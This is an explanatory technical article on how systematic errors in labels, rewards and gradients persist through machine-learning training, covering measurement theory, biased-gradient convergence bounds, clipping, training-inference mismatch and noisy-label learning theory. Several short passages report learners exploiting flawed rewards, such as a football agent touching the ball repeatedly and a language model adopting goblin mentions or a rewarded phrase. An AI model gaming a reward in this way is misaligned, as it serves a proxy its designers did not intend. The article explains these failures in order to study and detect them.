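# Biased labels, rewards and gradients: how systematic feedback errors persist in learning systems

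## Random error, systematic error and the signals a learner is trained on

Machine learning systems improve at a task by adjusting to feedback. The feedback may be a label, which gives the right answer for an example; a reward, which scores something the system did; or a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the system's internal settings. Any of these can be wrong. Errors that fall equally on both sides of the truth largely cancel over many examples, but if the errors lean one way, the system learns them along with the task, and neither more data nor longer training removes them.

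Evaluations and training metrics can miss systematic errors in a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for instance, traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins in the company's language models to a reward for playful style that tended to score creature words higher. The habit developed without a failed evaluation or a spike in any training metric.

### Labels, rewards and gradients

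In supervised learning the designers supply examples together with their answers. Take a system that estimates the weight of a parcel from a photograph. Each example pairs a photograph x with a label y, the weight in kilograms. The system itself is a function f with adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network can number in the billions. A loss function measures how far the output f(x) lies from y; a common choice is half the squared difference. Training then repeats one small step many times. As Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, set it out, the procedure draws a small batch of examples, averages the loss over the batch, computes the gradient g of that average, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it:

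θ_new = θ_old − η · g

The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

A wrong label enters the system through g. If the loss is half the squared difference, the gradient for one parcel is f(x) − y, multiplied by a term for how strongly each parameter affects the output. If the scale shows y + e instead of y, the first factor becomes f(x) − y − e. The error enters the step at full size, and nothing in the arithmetic separates it from real information about the parcel. Such errors are common. Studies cited by Song and colleagues found that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are corrupted. That range doesn't include the direction of the errors, which matters a great deal, because a learner trained on data in which annotators mistake dogs for cats learns something different from one trained on data in which the same number of mistakes are scattered over all the other animals.

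In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives scores for its actions instead of being shown the correct ones. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the agent's policy as a mapping from states to actions, and its reward as a single number that arrives at each time step and indicates how well the agent is performing. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the policy amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses.

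Policy gradients, a widely used family of methods, turn rewards directly into parameter changes. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes them as reinforcing actions that led to high returns and suppressing those that led to low ones. A return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The parameters move along the average of R · ∇ log π(a|s), where R is the return and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and R sets how far the parameters move in that direction, or whether they move the opposite way. An action that receives too high a reward therefore becomes more frequent than it should.

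A reward can be wrong because the program that computes it scores some cases incorrectly. Even if the program works perfectly, the designers may have chosen the wrong thing to compute. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

The gradient can be wrong even when every label and reward is right, because training software estimates it from samples, using convenient formulas. One example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on reasoning problems. It samples several responses to one question, has a checker score each 1 or 0, and credits each response with its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this credit is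 systematically too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones.

A simple calculation suggests one source of the bias, even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the model solves a hard question one time in ten and each group has eight responses. In 43% of groups all eight fail, so every score equals the group average and the group contributes no gradient. In the remaining groups, the average score is about 0.176, well above the true success rate of 0.1. Every response that influences training is therefore compared with a baseline that is too high.

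### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Feedback errors separate the target from the proxy. The target is what the designers want the system to learn, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable quantity that training uses in its place. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for rewards, writing r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the checker outputs. They point out that what counts as an error depends on the target. Rewarding a right answer that rests on flawed steps is an error if the designers want valid reasoning, but not if they care only about final answers.

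The science of measurement has long divided error into two components. JCGM, the joint committee responsible for the international vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and notes that its expectation is generally assumed to be zero. It defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". The notes to these definitions also give the two errors different reference points, which matters for learning systems. Random error is measured against the average of infinitely many repetitions, so repetition alone is enough to estimate its size. Systematic error is measured against the true value, or a standard of negligible uncertainty, which repetition cannot supply.

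Suppose we weigh a parcel n times and use the average reading as our estimate. Each reading is the true weight, plus a bias of 0.1 kg from a badly set scale, plus independent noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 kg. The error of the average is then 0.1 plus the average of n noise terms. In the expected squared error, the bias contributes 0.1² = 0.01, the noise contributes 1/n, and the cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The typical error, measured as the root mean square, is the square root of 0.01 + 1/n.

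| Number of labels | Part due to noise | Part due to bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1000 |

At 100 labels, noise and bias contribute equally to the total error. Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold cuts the total error by 29%, but another hundredfold increase cuts it by only about half a percent, because nearly all the remaining error is bias, which more data doesn't reduce.

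Meanwhile, the estimate looks more and more reliable. The usual 95% confidence interval, calculated from the scatter of the readings, is about ±0.2 kg with 100 labels and contains the true weight about 83% of the time. With 10,000 labels, it shrinks to ±0.02 kg and almost never contains the true weight.

A constant offset is the simplest systematic error, but a learning system can pick up much subtler ones. Suppose the scale reads 0.2 kg heavy for boxes and 0.2 kg light for envelopes, with equal numbers of each. The errors average to zero. But the system is given the photographs, and a system that minimises squared loss moves towards the average label for each kind of input it can tell apart, so it learns to add 0.2 kg for boxes and subtract 0.2 kg for envelopes. For a learner, error is random only if it averages to zero and does not depend on anything the learner can detect or control. Song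 and colleagues make this distinction for numerical labels, separating additive noise, which is independent of the input, from instance-dependent noise, which is a function of it.

"Control" becomes relevant in reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behaviour determines which errors occur. Gupta and Joshi, following an earlier controlled study, call a reward error random if, among responses that deserve the same reward, it is independent of the question and the response's content. An error that correlates with some feature of the response, such as a particular word or layout, is systematic, and training can teach a policy to produce or avoid that feature.

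A small systematic error in the reward can have a large effect on what a model learns. Suppose a certain phrase makes no difference to the quality of a response, but the reward is 0.05 higher on average when the phrase appears. Let p be the probability that the model uses the phrase, controlled by a single parameter, the log-odds of p. The policy gradient for this parameter is 0.05 · p · (1 − p). Random noise in the reward adds nothing to the gradient on average, and the gradient is positive at every p between 0 and 1, so p rises towards 1. The phrase ends up in nearly every response because of a bias of 0.05, whereas the bias of 0.1 in the weighing example produced an error of only 0.1. In practice, two things limit this process. The gradient is close to zero when p is, so a phrase the model almost never produces is barely reinforced, and designers often add a penalty for moving far from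 the original model.

"Bias" here means systematic error in the feedback, which differs from several other uses of the word. Bias as social prejudice is the unfair treatment of groups of people. Systematic errors in feedback may cause it, but most of the errors above have nothing to do with it. In the bias-variance trade-off, bias is the average error that a learning method makes because its assumptions are too rigid for the task. A more flexible model reduces this kind of bias but reproduces systematic errors in the labels more faithfully. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) describes the "label bias problem", a flaw in certain sequence models that favour states with few possible successors because each state must pass on all the probability it receives. This flaw occurs even when every training label is correct.

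### Why training curves can look healthy

Practitioners usually track a system's score on the training data and its score on a validation set of examples held back from training. The validation score helps them detect a system that has merely memorised its training examples, but not a bias in the labels if the same faulty scale weighed both sets. Suppose the scale reads 0.1 kg too high on average, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 kg. If its readings are used as labels, a system that always outputs the true weight has an expected squared error of 1.01 kg², while one that always adds 0.1 kg to the true weight has an expected squared error of 1.00 kg², so validation ranks the less accurate system first.

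The gap between a reward and the correct answer can widen as training proceeds. Some methods train a language model without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and each answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of rewards that matched the true answers fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising, so the decline could not be seen from the reward alone.

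During training, the parameters settle where the computed gradient averages to zero. If the labels run 0.1 kg heavy, this happens at the true weight plus 0.1 kg. The steps shrink and the loss stops falling, just as they would at the right answer, so a flat loss curve, normally a sign that training has worked, doesn't reveal the error. Repeating the process with new readings doesn't reveal it either, because two averages of a million readings each would typically differ by only about 0.0014 kg, while both would be about 0.1 kg too high. A bias in the gradient computation has the same effect, and leaves an error floor, a distance from the target that remains however long training runs.

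Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this kind of settling on individual mathematics problems. They too rewarded agreement with the majority answer, and they recorded how often that answer changed from one step to the next. It changed often early in training and later stopped changing, which looks like convergence, but on many problems it had stopped at a wrong answer. They examined the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500, on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, ended up degraded or was wrong throughout. On these problems, the correct answer was the majority answer in about 58% of steps at the start and in almost none by the last third of training. Some decline is built into the comparison because they picked the problems by how they ended, but the loss of a correct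 majority is still real, and it could not be detected from the steadiness of the votes.

An average can also rise while many individual cases get worse. If 60 problems out of 100 go from 80% to 100% accuracy and 20 others fall from 50% to zero, the overall score rises by two points. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tracked each problem separately. Pooled over three models, 21.6% of problems lost accuracy and only 0.7% were newly learned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fared worst on MATH-500, with 53.8% of problems degraded and 0.2% learned, yet its pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Unless the published score comes from an earlier point in the run, many of the degraded problems must have kept some of their accuracy, because the final score could not have exceeded 46.2% if they had all dropped to zero. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, only 0.8%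 of the same problems got worse.

Designers can detect each of these failures with an independent measure, a more trustworthy score that they keep out of training and use to check the training signal. It serves as the reference standard in the metrologists' definition. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report such a score, which they call an oracle reward, next to the training reward, and that they break results down by problem and by category. Designers often use a proxy because the target is difficult or impossible to measure, so an independent measure can be hard to find. It also has to come from a source with different faults, since a second reading from the same scale would also be 0.1 kg too heavy.

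## Biased gradients and the error floor (from 1951)

The standard method for learning from noisy feedback began as a procedure for running experiments. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a quantity x, such as the dose of a drug, and then observes a random response y. The expected response M(x) rises with x in some unknown way, and the experimenter wants the level θ at which it equals a chosen value α. The procedure starts from a guess and repeats the step

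x_new = x_old + a_n · (α − y_n)

so a response above α lowers the next dose and a response below α raises it.

The steps a_n must shrink, but not too quickly. Each step adds the noise of one observation to x, with a variance proportional to a_n², so the noise dies out only if the squares of the steps have a finite sum. The steps themselves must add up to infinity, or x could fail to reach θ from a bad first guess. Steps of a_n = 1/n meet both requirements. With such steps, Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance from θ falls to zero, provided that the responses are bounded and that M never decreases and has a positive slope at θ.

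Averaging is a special case. If α is zero and y_n is the current estimate of a parcel's weight minus a new scale reading, steps of 1/n make x the running average of the readings. Stochastic gradient descent, the training procedure from the previous section, has the same form. In that case, y_n is the gradient of the loss on a random batch, α is zero, and θ is the point where the true gradient is zero.

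The proof refers only to the expected response, so the procedure still converges when readings are biased, but to a different point. Suppose the experimenter wants the dose at which half of the animals respond, but mistakes 5% of the non-responders for responders. At a dose where a share F truly respond, the expected recorded share is F + 0.05 · (1 − F), which equals one half when F is about 0.474. The procedure therefore converges to the dose at which about 47.4% of the animals respond.

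### A constant bias on a quadratic loss

Take a model with a single parameter x and the loss f(x) = ½μx², whose minimum lies at zero. The constant μ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the minimum. The true gradient is μx, but suppose the training software computes μx + b, with the same error b at every step. The update becomes

x_new = x_old − η · (μ · x_old + b)

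and x stops changing at −b/μ. With a small learning rate η, each step shrinks the distance to that point by the factor 1 − ημ, just as it would shrink the distance to the true minimum without the bias. The excess loss at the end is ½μ · (b/μ)² = b²/(2μ). With μ = 0.1 and b = 0.05, x settles at −0.5 with an excess loss of 0.0125. The computed gradient there is zero, while the true gradient is −0.05.

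A small bias raises the loss more in flat directions, where μ is small. Training stops only where the true slope is steep enough to cancel b, and in a flat direction that point is far from the minimum. At μ = 1 the bias moves x by 0.05 and adds 0.00125 to the loss, but at μ = 0.01 the same bias moves x by 5 and adds 0.125. The loss at a given distance is lower in the flat direction, but the final loss is still higher because loss grows with the square of the distance.

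The error in flat directions also takes longer to build up. If training starts at the true minimum with η = 0.1, then after 100 steps x has moved by 0.48 at μ = 0.01 and by 0.32 at μ = 0.1. The steeper direction has reached nearly two thirds of its final displacement of 0.5, while the flat one has reached less than a tenth of its final displacement of 5. A short run therefore accumulates only part of the error that the bias eventually causes, and further training makes the model worse.

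### The bound for general losses

Real models have many parameters, and the error in the gradient usually changes as they move. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give bounds that cover this case. They split the computed gradient g into three parts:

g = ∇f(x) + b(x) + n

Here ∇f(x) is the true gradient, b(x) is the bias, which may depend on the parameters, and n is noise with mean zero. They then limit the size of the bias by

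‖b(x)‖² ≤ m · ‖∇f(x)‖² + ζ²

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The number m, between 0 and 1, describes a relative bias that shrinks along with the true gradient. The constant ζ² describes a fixed bias that can remain when the true gradient is zero.

For a sufficiently small learning rate, they show that one update changes the expected loss by at most

−(η/2) · (1 − m) · ‖∇f(x)‖² + (η/2) · ζ² + (η²/2) · Lσ²

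where σ² is the part of the noise variance that doesn't depend on the gradient, and L limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point. The negative term is progress. Once the squared length of the true gradient has fallen to ζ²/(1 − m), the bias can cancel all of it. Over a long run, the average squared gradient comes down to at most ζ²/(1 − m), plus a noise term of ηLσ²/(1 − m).

A smaller learning rate reduces the noise term but not the bias term. In each step, progress and the effect of bias are both proportional to η, so halving η halves both and they still balance at the same point. The harm from noise is proportional to η², so it falls to a quarter. The following figures are for the quadratic example with μ = 0.1 and b = 0.05, with noise of standard deviation 1 added to every gradient, after training until the average loss settles.

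| Learning rate | Excess loss from noise | Excess loss from bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0251 | 0.0125 | 0.0376 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0125 | 0.0128 |

At the largest learning rate, most of the excess loss comes from noise, so a practitioner could easily overlook the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich saw this in a ten-dimensional least-squares problem with a fixed learning rate, where a small bias affected the final accuracy only if they added no noise. Shrinking the steps as Robbins and Monro prescribed would remove the loss due to noise and leave an excess loss of 0.0125.

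The quadratic example meets the bound exactly. Its bias is constant, so m = 0 and ζ² = b² = 0.0025, and the true gradient at the settling point is −0.05, whose square is also 0.0025. For functions whose squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss, Ajalloeian and Stich also derive a floor on the loss of ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)), which again gives 0.0125 for the quadratic. The factor 1 − m is also tight, because they construct a bias with a fixed direction and a length that grows with the true gradient, for which training can only settle where the squared gradient equals ζ²/(1 − m). With m = 0.5, this is twice the floor for m = 0.

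If the bias is purely relative, so that ζ² = 0 and m < 1, the floor disappears. The bias is always shorter than the true gradient and cannot reverse it, so the average step still leads downhill, and the bias vanishes with the gradient at the minimum. Halving every gradient, for instance, has the same effect as halving the learning rate. In general, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m), or 1/(1 − m)² where noise dominates, but the end point does not change. Whether a bias shrinks with the gradient therefore matters more than its size at the start of training.

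A floor exists only if the loss eventually becomes steep enough to outweigh the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich show what can happen otherwise with the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and a straight line with slope 1 or −1 further out. They subtract 2 from every gradient. For x above 1, the true gradient is 1 and the computed one is −1, so each step increases x by η and x grows without limit. The bound on the gradient still holds, since the true squared gradient never exceeds 1 and the floor in that bound is 4, but on such a loss a small gradient doesn't imply that x is near the minimum.

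### Adaptive steps and growing samples

Most neural networks train with adaptive methods, which give each parameter its own step length based on its past gradients. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, extended the theory to two of these methods, Adagrad and RMSProp. After n steps, the expected squared gradient is of order log n/√n, which matches known results for unbiased gradients, plus a term that depends on the bias. If the bias is constant, this term never vanishes. Rescaling the steps can't be expected to help, because an average gradient of zero is still zero when multiplied by a positive factor.

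A bias that shrinks during training need not slow learning. In a least-squares experiment with Adagrad, Surendran and colleagues added a bias of n^(−α) at step n. When α was at least 1/4, the loss fell at the same rate as without bias. Bias that comes from estimating the gradient with too few random samples is usually inversely proportional to the number of samples, so that number only has to grow like n^(1/4), a tenfold increase over the first 10,000 steps.

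Chen and Luss (2018) studied a related case in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators*. A consistent estimator comes arbitrarily close to the true value, with probability approaching one, as its sample grows, but it can still be biased at every finite sample size. For example, the variance of N measurements around their own mean is on average too low by a fraction 1/N. Rewards normalised within a group of responses have a similar kind of bias. The paper's motivating application was a neural network on a graph, where computing the exact gradient for one node requires information from its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. Sampling a few nodes per layer takes much less computation, but the resulting gradient is biased because the network applies a nonlinear function to the sampled average.

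Chen and Luss proved that stochastic gradient descent with biased but consistent gradient estimators converges at the same rate as with unbiased ones, with high probability, if the samples are large enough. Their strongest result limits the error, as a share of the true gradient, to an amount inversely proportional to the planned number of steps. This condition is hard to meet near the minimum, where the true gradient is close to zero and even a small fixed error is a large share of it. If a practitioner keeps the sample size constant to save computation, the bias and the resulting error floor will generally remain.

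### Compression, clipping and truncation

Engineers introduce many gradient biases deliberately, to save resources or make training more stable. For example, machines that share the work of training must exchange gradients, which have one entry per parameter. Top-k compression reduces this traffic by sending only the k largest of the d entries. The discarded entries are the smallest, so they account for at most a fraction 1 − k/d of the gradient's squared length. For an exact gradient, this is a purely relative bias with m = 1 − k/d, and training still reaches the right end point. In theory, this can slow training by a factor of up to d/k, or 100 if machines send 1% of the entries. When Ajalloeian and Stich sent 1% of the entries while training ResNet18, an image classifier, top-k reached about the same training error as full gradients, but more slowly. Sending a random 1% slowed training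 much more.

Noise can turn this relative bias into a fixed one. Suppose half of the batches give the gradient (5, 2) and the other half give (−5, 2). The true average is (0, 2). If a machine sends only the entry largest in magnitude, the batches contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 0), which average to zero. The second parameter never moves, even though its gradient is 2 in every batch.

Error feedback repairs this by keeping what the compression discards. Each machine holds a memory e, initially zero, and at every step it

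- adds the new gradient, multiplied by the learning rate, to e;
- sends the k largest entries of the sum;
- stores the remaining entries as the new e.

Suppose two machines see the gradients (5, 2) and (−5, 2) at every step, and the learning rate is 1. At the first step, both send their entry of size 5 and store (0, 2). After the second step they store (0, 4). At the third step their sums are (5, 6) and (−5, 6), and both send the 6. Averaged across the two machines, the total sent over the three steps is (0, 6), which is three times the true gradient of (0, 2). In general, the parameters minus the average stored error follow the path that the uncompressed gradients would have produced. No gradient information is lost, but some of it arrives after the parameters have already moved, so the method needs the stored errors to stay small. It can only restore information that the machine already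 had, so it would not correct a wrong label.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ. Practitioners use it to prevent sudden jumps and, in private learning, to limit the influence of any one person's data. It creates a bias when long gradients tend to point one way. If nine examples out of ten have gradient −1 and the tenth has gradient 9, the average is zero and the parameter should not move. Clipping at 1 changes the average to −0.8. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that with noisy gradients, clipped training cannot be guaranteed to reach the true optimum, even with arbitrarily small steps. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, gives their floor on the squared gradient as on the order of σ⁴/τ² once τ exceeds the noise level σ, so raising the threshold tenfold lowers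 the floor a hundredfold.

Some systems choose the threshold automatically, for instance as the median length of recent gradients. Shulgin shows that this also leaves a bias. In a simple case, half of the examples have the loss ½x² and the other half ½(x + 2)², so the average loss is lowest at x = −1. From a positive starting point, the two gradients are x and x + 2. If the threshold is the lower of the two, clipping reduces both to x, and training stops at x = 0, where the gradient of the average loss is still 1. Clipping a steadily smaller share of the gradients as training proceeds removes the bias. In private learning, however, the higher threshold this requires means adding more noise to protect the data.

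Truncated backpropagation biases the gradient in a different way, by ignoring a parameter's effects beyond a fixed number of steps. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, so a parameter can affect the loss many steps later, and tracing every such effect takes a lot of computation. Suppose a small increase in some parameter lowers the loss by 1 unit within ten steps and raises it by 2 units twenty steps later. Gradient descent would increase the parameter if it used a gradient truncated at ten steps, but decrease it if it used the full gradient. The bias in this example is larger than the true gradient, and averaging over more batches doesn't remove it because every batch omits the same late effects.

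### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses an inference engine to sample responses quickly and a separate program, the trainer, to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they differ in their low-level code, their numerical precision, and the order in which they add numbers. The order can change the result slightly because computers round as they add. The two programs therefore assign different probabilities to the same token (a word or piece of a word).

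*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that the policy gradient is biased if the responses don't come from the distribution whose probabilities the formula differentiates. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and either choice earns a reward of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.50, but the sampler draws it with probability 0.51. With the log-odds of A as the parameter, each A contributes +0.5 to the gradient and each B contributes −0.5. The average is 0.51 · 0.5 − 0.49 · 0.5 = 0.01, so training makes A more likely even though A is no better than B.

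Subtracting the average reward of a group of responses would remove the effect in this example. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains why the effect returns in longer responses. The expected reward is above the group's average partway through a promising solution and below it after a mistake. The bias therefore moves the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities in promising passages and away from them in failing ones.

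To measure the damage, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM, a widely used inference engine, with VeXact, an engine built to match the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The main experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in batches of 512. It used each batch for only one gradient update, so the responses would come from the current policy if the inference engine and the trainer agreed. Every 20 steps, it tested the model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

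With vLLM, the model improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the test reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training and test rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534. This is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a run, though the comparison used only one random seed. In smaller experiments with GRPO, which updates the model several times per batch, VeXact also did better with two more seeds and with a Llama model.

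In one of the GRPO runs, on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps. The usual warning signal, an estimate of how far the policy moves in each update, stayed nearly flat and close to that of the healthy run. In this set-up, the estimate compared the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones and did not use the sampler's probabilities, so a monitor could easily miss the problem.

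One correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, usually with an upper limit on the ratio. Another, score centering, subtracts the average contribution under the sampler, which in the two-token example is exactly the spurious 0.01. Li and colleagues tested both by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In one condition, the sampler used 8-bit numbers to save memory. In the other, the sampler was stale, meaning that it kept the initial parameters for the whole run while the trainer's were updated. This is an extreme version of the delay in systems that sample and train at the same time. The untrained model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles.

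| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| No mismatch, for reference | 46.5% | 46.5% |

With only 64 test puzzles, the differences between the corrections in the 8-bit column are too small to rank them, but all three recover most of the points lost to the mismatch. With the stale sampler, only the two corrections combined do so, and they still end 14.5 points short of training without a mismatch. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two errors develop. The rounding error stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token throughout training, so it biased every update by roughly the same amount. The staleness error grows with the distance the trainer has moved. Any bias left after correction enters the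 next update, moves the trainer further, and enlarges the next error.

The quadratic example shows why such a loop is dangerous. If the constant b is replaced with −c · x, a bias that grows with the distance from the minimum, each step multiplies x by 1 − η(μ − c). When c is larger than μ, this factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. The remedy for a stale sampler is to copy the trainer's current parameters into it before the gap becomes too large. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that this prevented collapses that token-by-token corrections had failed to stop.

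Rounding errors don't obviously form such a loop, so the collapse in the VeXact comparison remains partly unexplained. It began after 280 steps, and a 40-step experiment cannot rule out that the rounding error starts to grow later. Even with a corrected gradient, the parameters that work best in the trainer's arithmetic may not work best in the inference engine that will run the model, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* calls a deployment gap. Closing that gap requires the two programs to produce the same results. Switching both to FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more finely than the usual BF16, brings their results closer, while VeXact makes them identical but runs slower.

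## Wrong labels in learning theory (from 1988)

A wrong label also puts an error into the gradient, but whether that changes the final classifier depends on which labels are wrong. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) analyses the mildest case, in which every label is wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half, and the errors are independent of each other and of the example being labelled. Its running example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight. The official searches every traveller for a while, records who was smuggling, and then adopts the rule that best fits the records. Some records are wrong because the official overlooks a stash or blames a traveller for goods that someone else hid in the luggage.

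### Random flips

A rule disagrees with a record if the rule is wrong and the record is right, or if the rule is right and the record is wrong. For a rule with a true error rate of d, these two events have probabilities d · (1 − e) and (1 − d) · e. Their sum is

measured error = e + (1 − 2e) · d

Because 1 − 2e is positive, a rule with a lower true error also has a lower measured error. With e = 0.3, true errors of 5% and 20% are measured as 32% and 38%. Both figures are far too high, but the better rule still has the lower one, and with enough records the official will choose it.

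The flips do bias the estimated probabilities. If 90% of the travellers who fit some description are smugglers, the official records only 66% of them as smugglers (0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3). Random flips move every probability towards one half but never past it, so the best yes-or-no rule stays the same. However, a system that outputs probabilities learns the wrong ones.

The noise also increases the amount of data needed, because it shrinks a true gap of 15 points between two rules to 6. Without noise, if one of N candidate rules is perfect, (1/ε) · ln(N/δ) records are enough to find a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, an error below 20% and 98% confidence, that is 55 records. With 30% of the records wrong, Angluin and Laird's bound rises to about 3,600. Part of the increase comes from a loose proof, since a tighter bound by Laird grows with 1/ε instead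 of 1/ε². The rest comes from a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 6.25 at e = 0.3, 25 at e = 0.4 and 2,500 at e = 0.49. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this result to infinite families of rules and proves that no method can do substantially better.

The official does not need to know e in advance. A perfect rule disagrees with the records at a rate of exactly e, so the lowest disagreement among all the rules is an estimate of e. This works only if one of the rules is perfect. A lowest disagreement of 32% could come from a perfect rule when 32% of the records are wrong, or from the rule above, with its true error of 5%, when 30% of the records are wrong.

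Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can also take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, even for rules that only require every feature on some list to be present. They found an efficient alternative for one family of logical formulas, and *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) showed how to adapt many other efficient algorithms to randomly flipped labels. One exception was parity rules, which depend on whether the number of active features in some set is odd or even.

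Designers usually minimise a smooth loss instead of counting disagreements, and the ranking argument may then no longer apply. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, cite an earlier proof that even mild random flips can reduce simple models, typically linear ones, to near-random guessing. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to fit the probabilities of the recorded labels avoids this, because those probabilities stay on the correct side of one half.

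### Errors chosen by an adversary

Random flips are harmless in the long run because they don't depend on the content of the examples. In the malicious model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary replaces each example with probability β. The adversary knows the true rule and the learner's current state, and can substitute any example. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that for almost any family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless β is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error below 10%, β must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

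Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose rules A and B agree on most cases, but u cases are positive under A and negative under B, and w cases are the reverse. If A is true, u cases make up 10% of the genuine positive examples and w cases make up 10% of the genuine negative ones. The adversary then inserts w cases into the positive examples and u cases into the negative ones. If B is true, u and w swap roles throughout. At β = 1/11, u and w cases each make up 9.1% of the positive examples and 9.1% of the negative examples, whichever rule is true. The learner can only guess which rule is true, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

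More data does not help here, since every new example comes from the same mixture. A learner that needs 90% accuracy can therefore overcome random flips in 30% of labels, but not malicious errors in 10% of examples. Kearns and Li also show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds when the malicious error rate β is below ε/4, where ε is the error the designers accept. The tolerable rate is therefore roughly proportional to ε. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in several adversarial models.

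Random errors can be just as harmful if the learner sees only one class. Kearns and Li prove the limit of ε/(1 + ε) for a learner that receives only supposedly positive examples, some of which are randomly drawn negatives. This learner knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. With examples of both classes, it could compare how often each kind of case appears under each label.

### Class-conditional noise moves the threshold

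Real annotators are seldom adversaries, but they often mislabel one class more than the other. A customs official, for example, is probably more likely to miss a smuggler than to accuse an innocent traveller. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studied this case, called class-conditional noise, in which the error rate depends only on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the share of positive examples that annotators label negative, and ρ₋ the share of negative examples that they label positive. The paper assumes that ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1.

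Take all cases with the same features, and let p be the share of them that are truly positive. The share that annotators record as positive is

q = (1 − ρ₊) · p + ρ₋ · (1 − p)

A learner with plenty of data learns q and predicts "positive" where q exceeds one half. Solving for p gives the threshold that it applies to the true probability:

p > (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If the two rates are equal, the threshold is one half, in agreement with Angluin and Laird. Otherwise it moves.

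| Positives recorded as negative | Negatives recorded as positive | True probability needed for a "positive" prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.625 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.83 |
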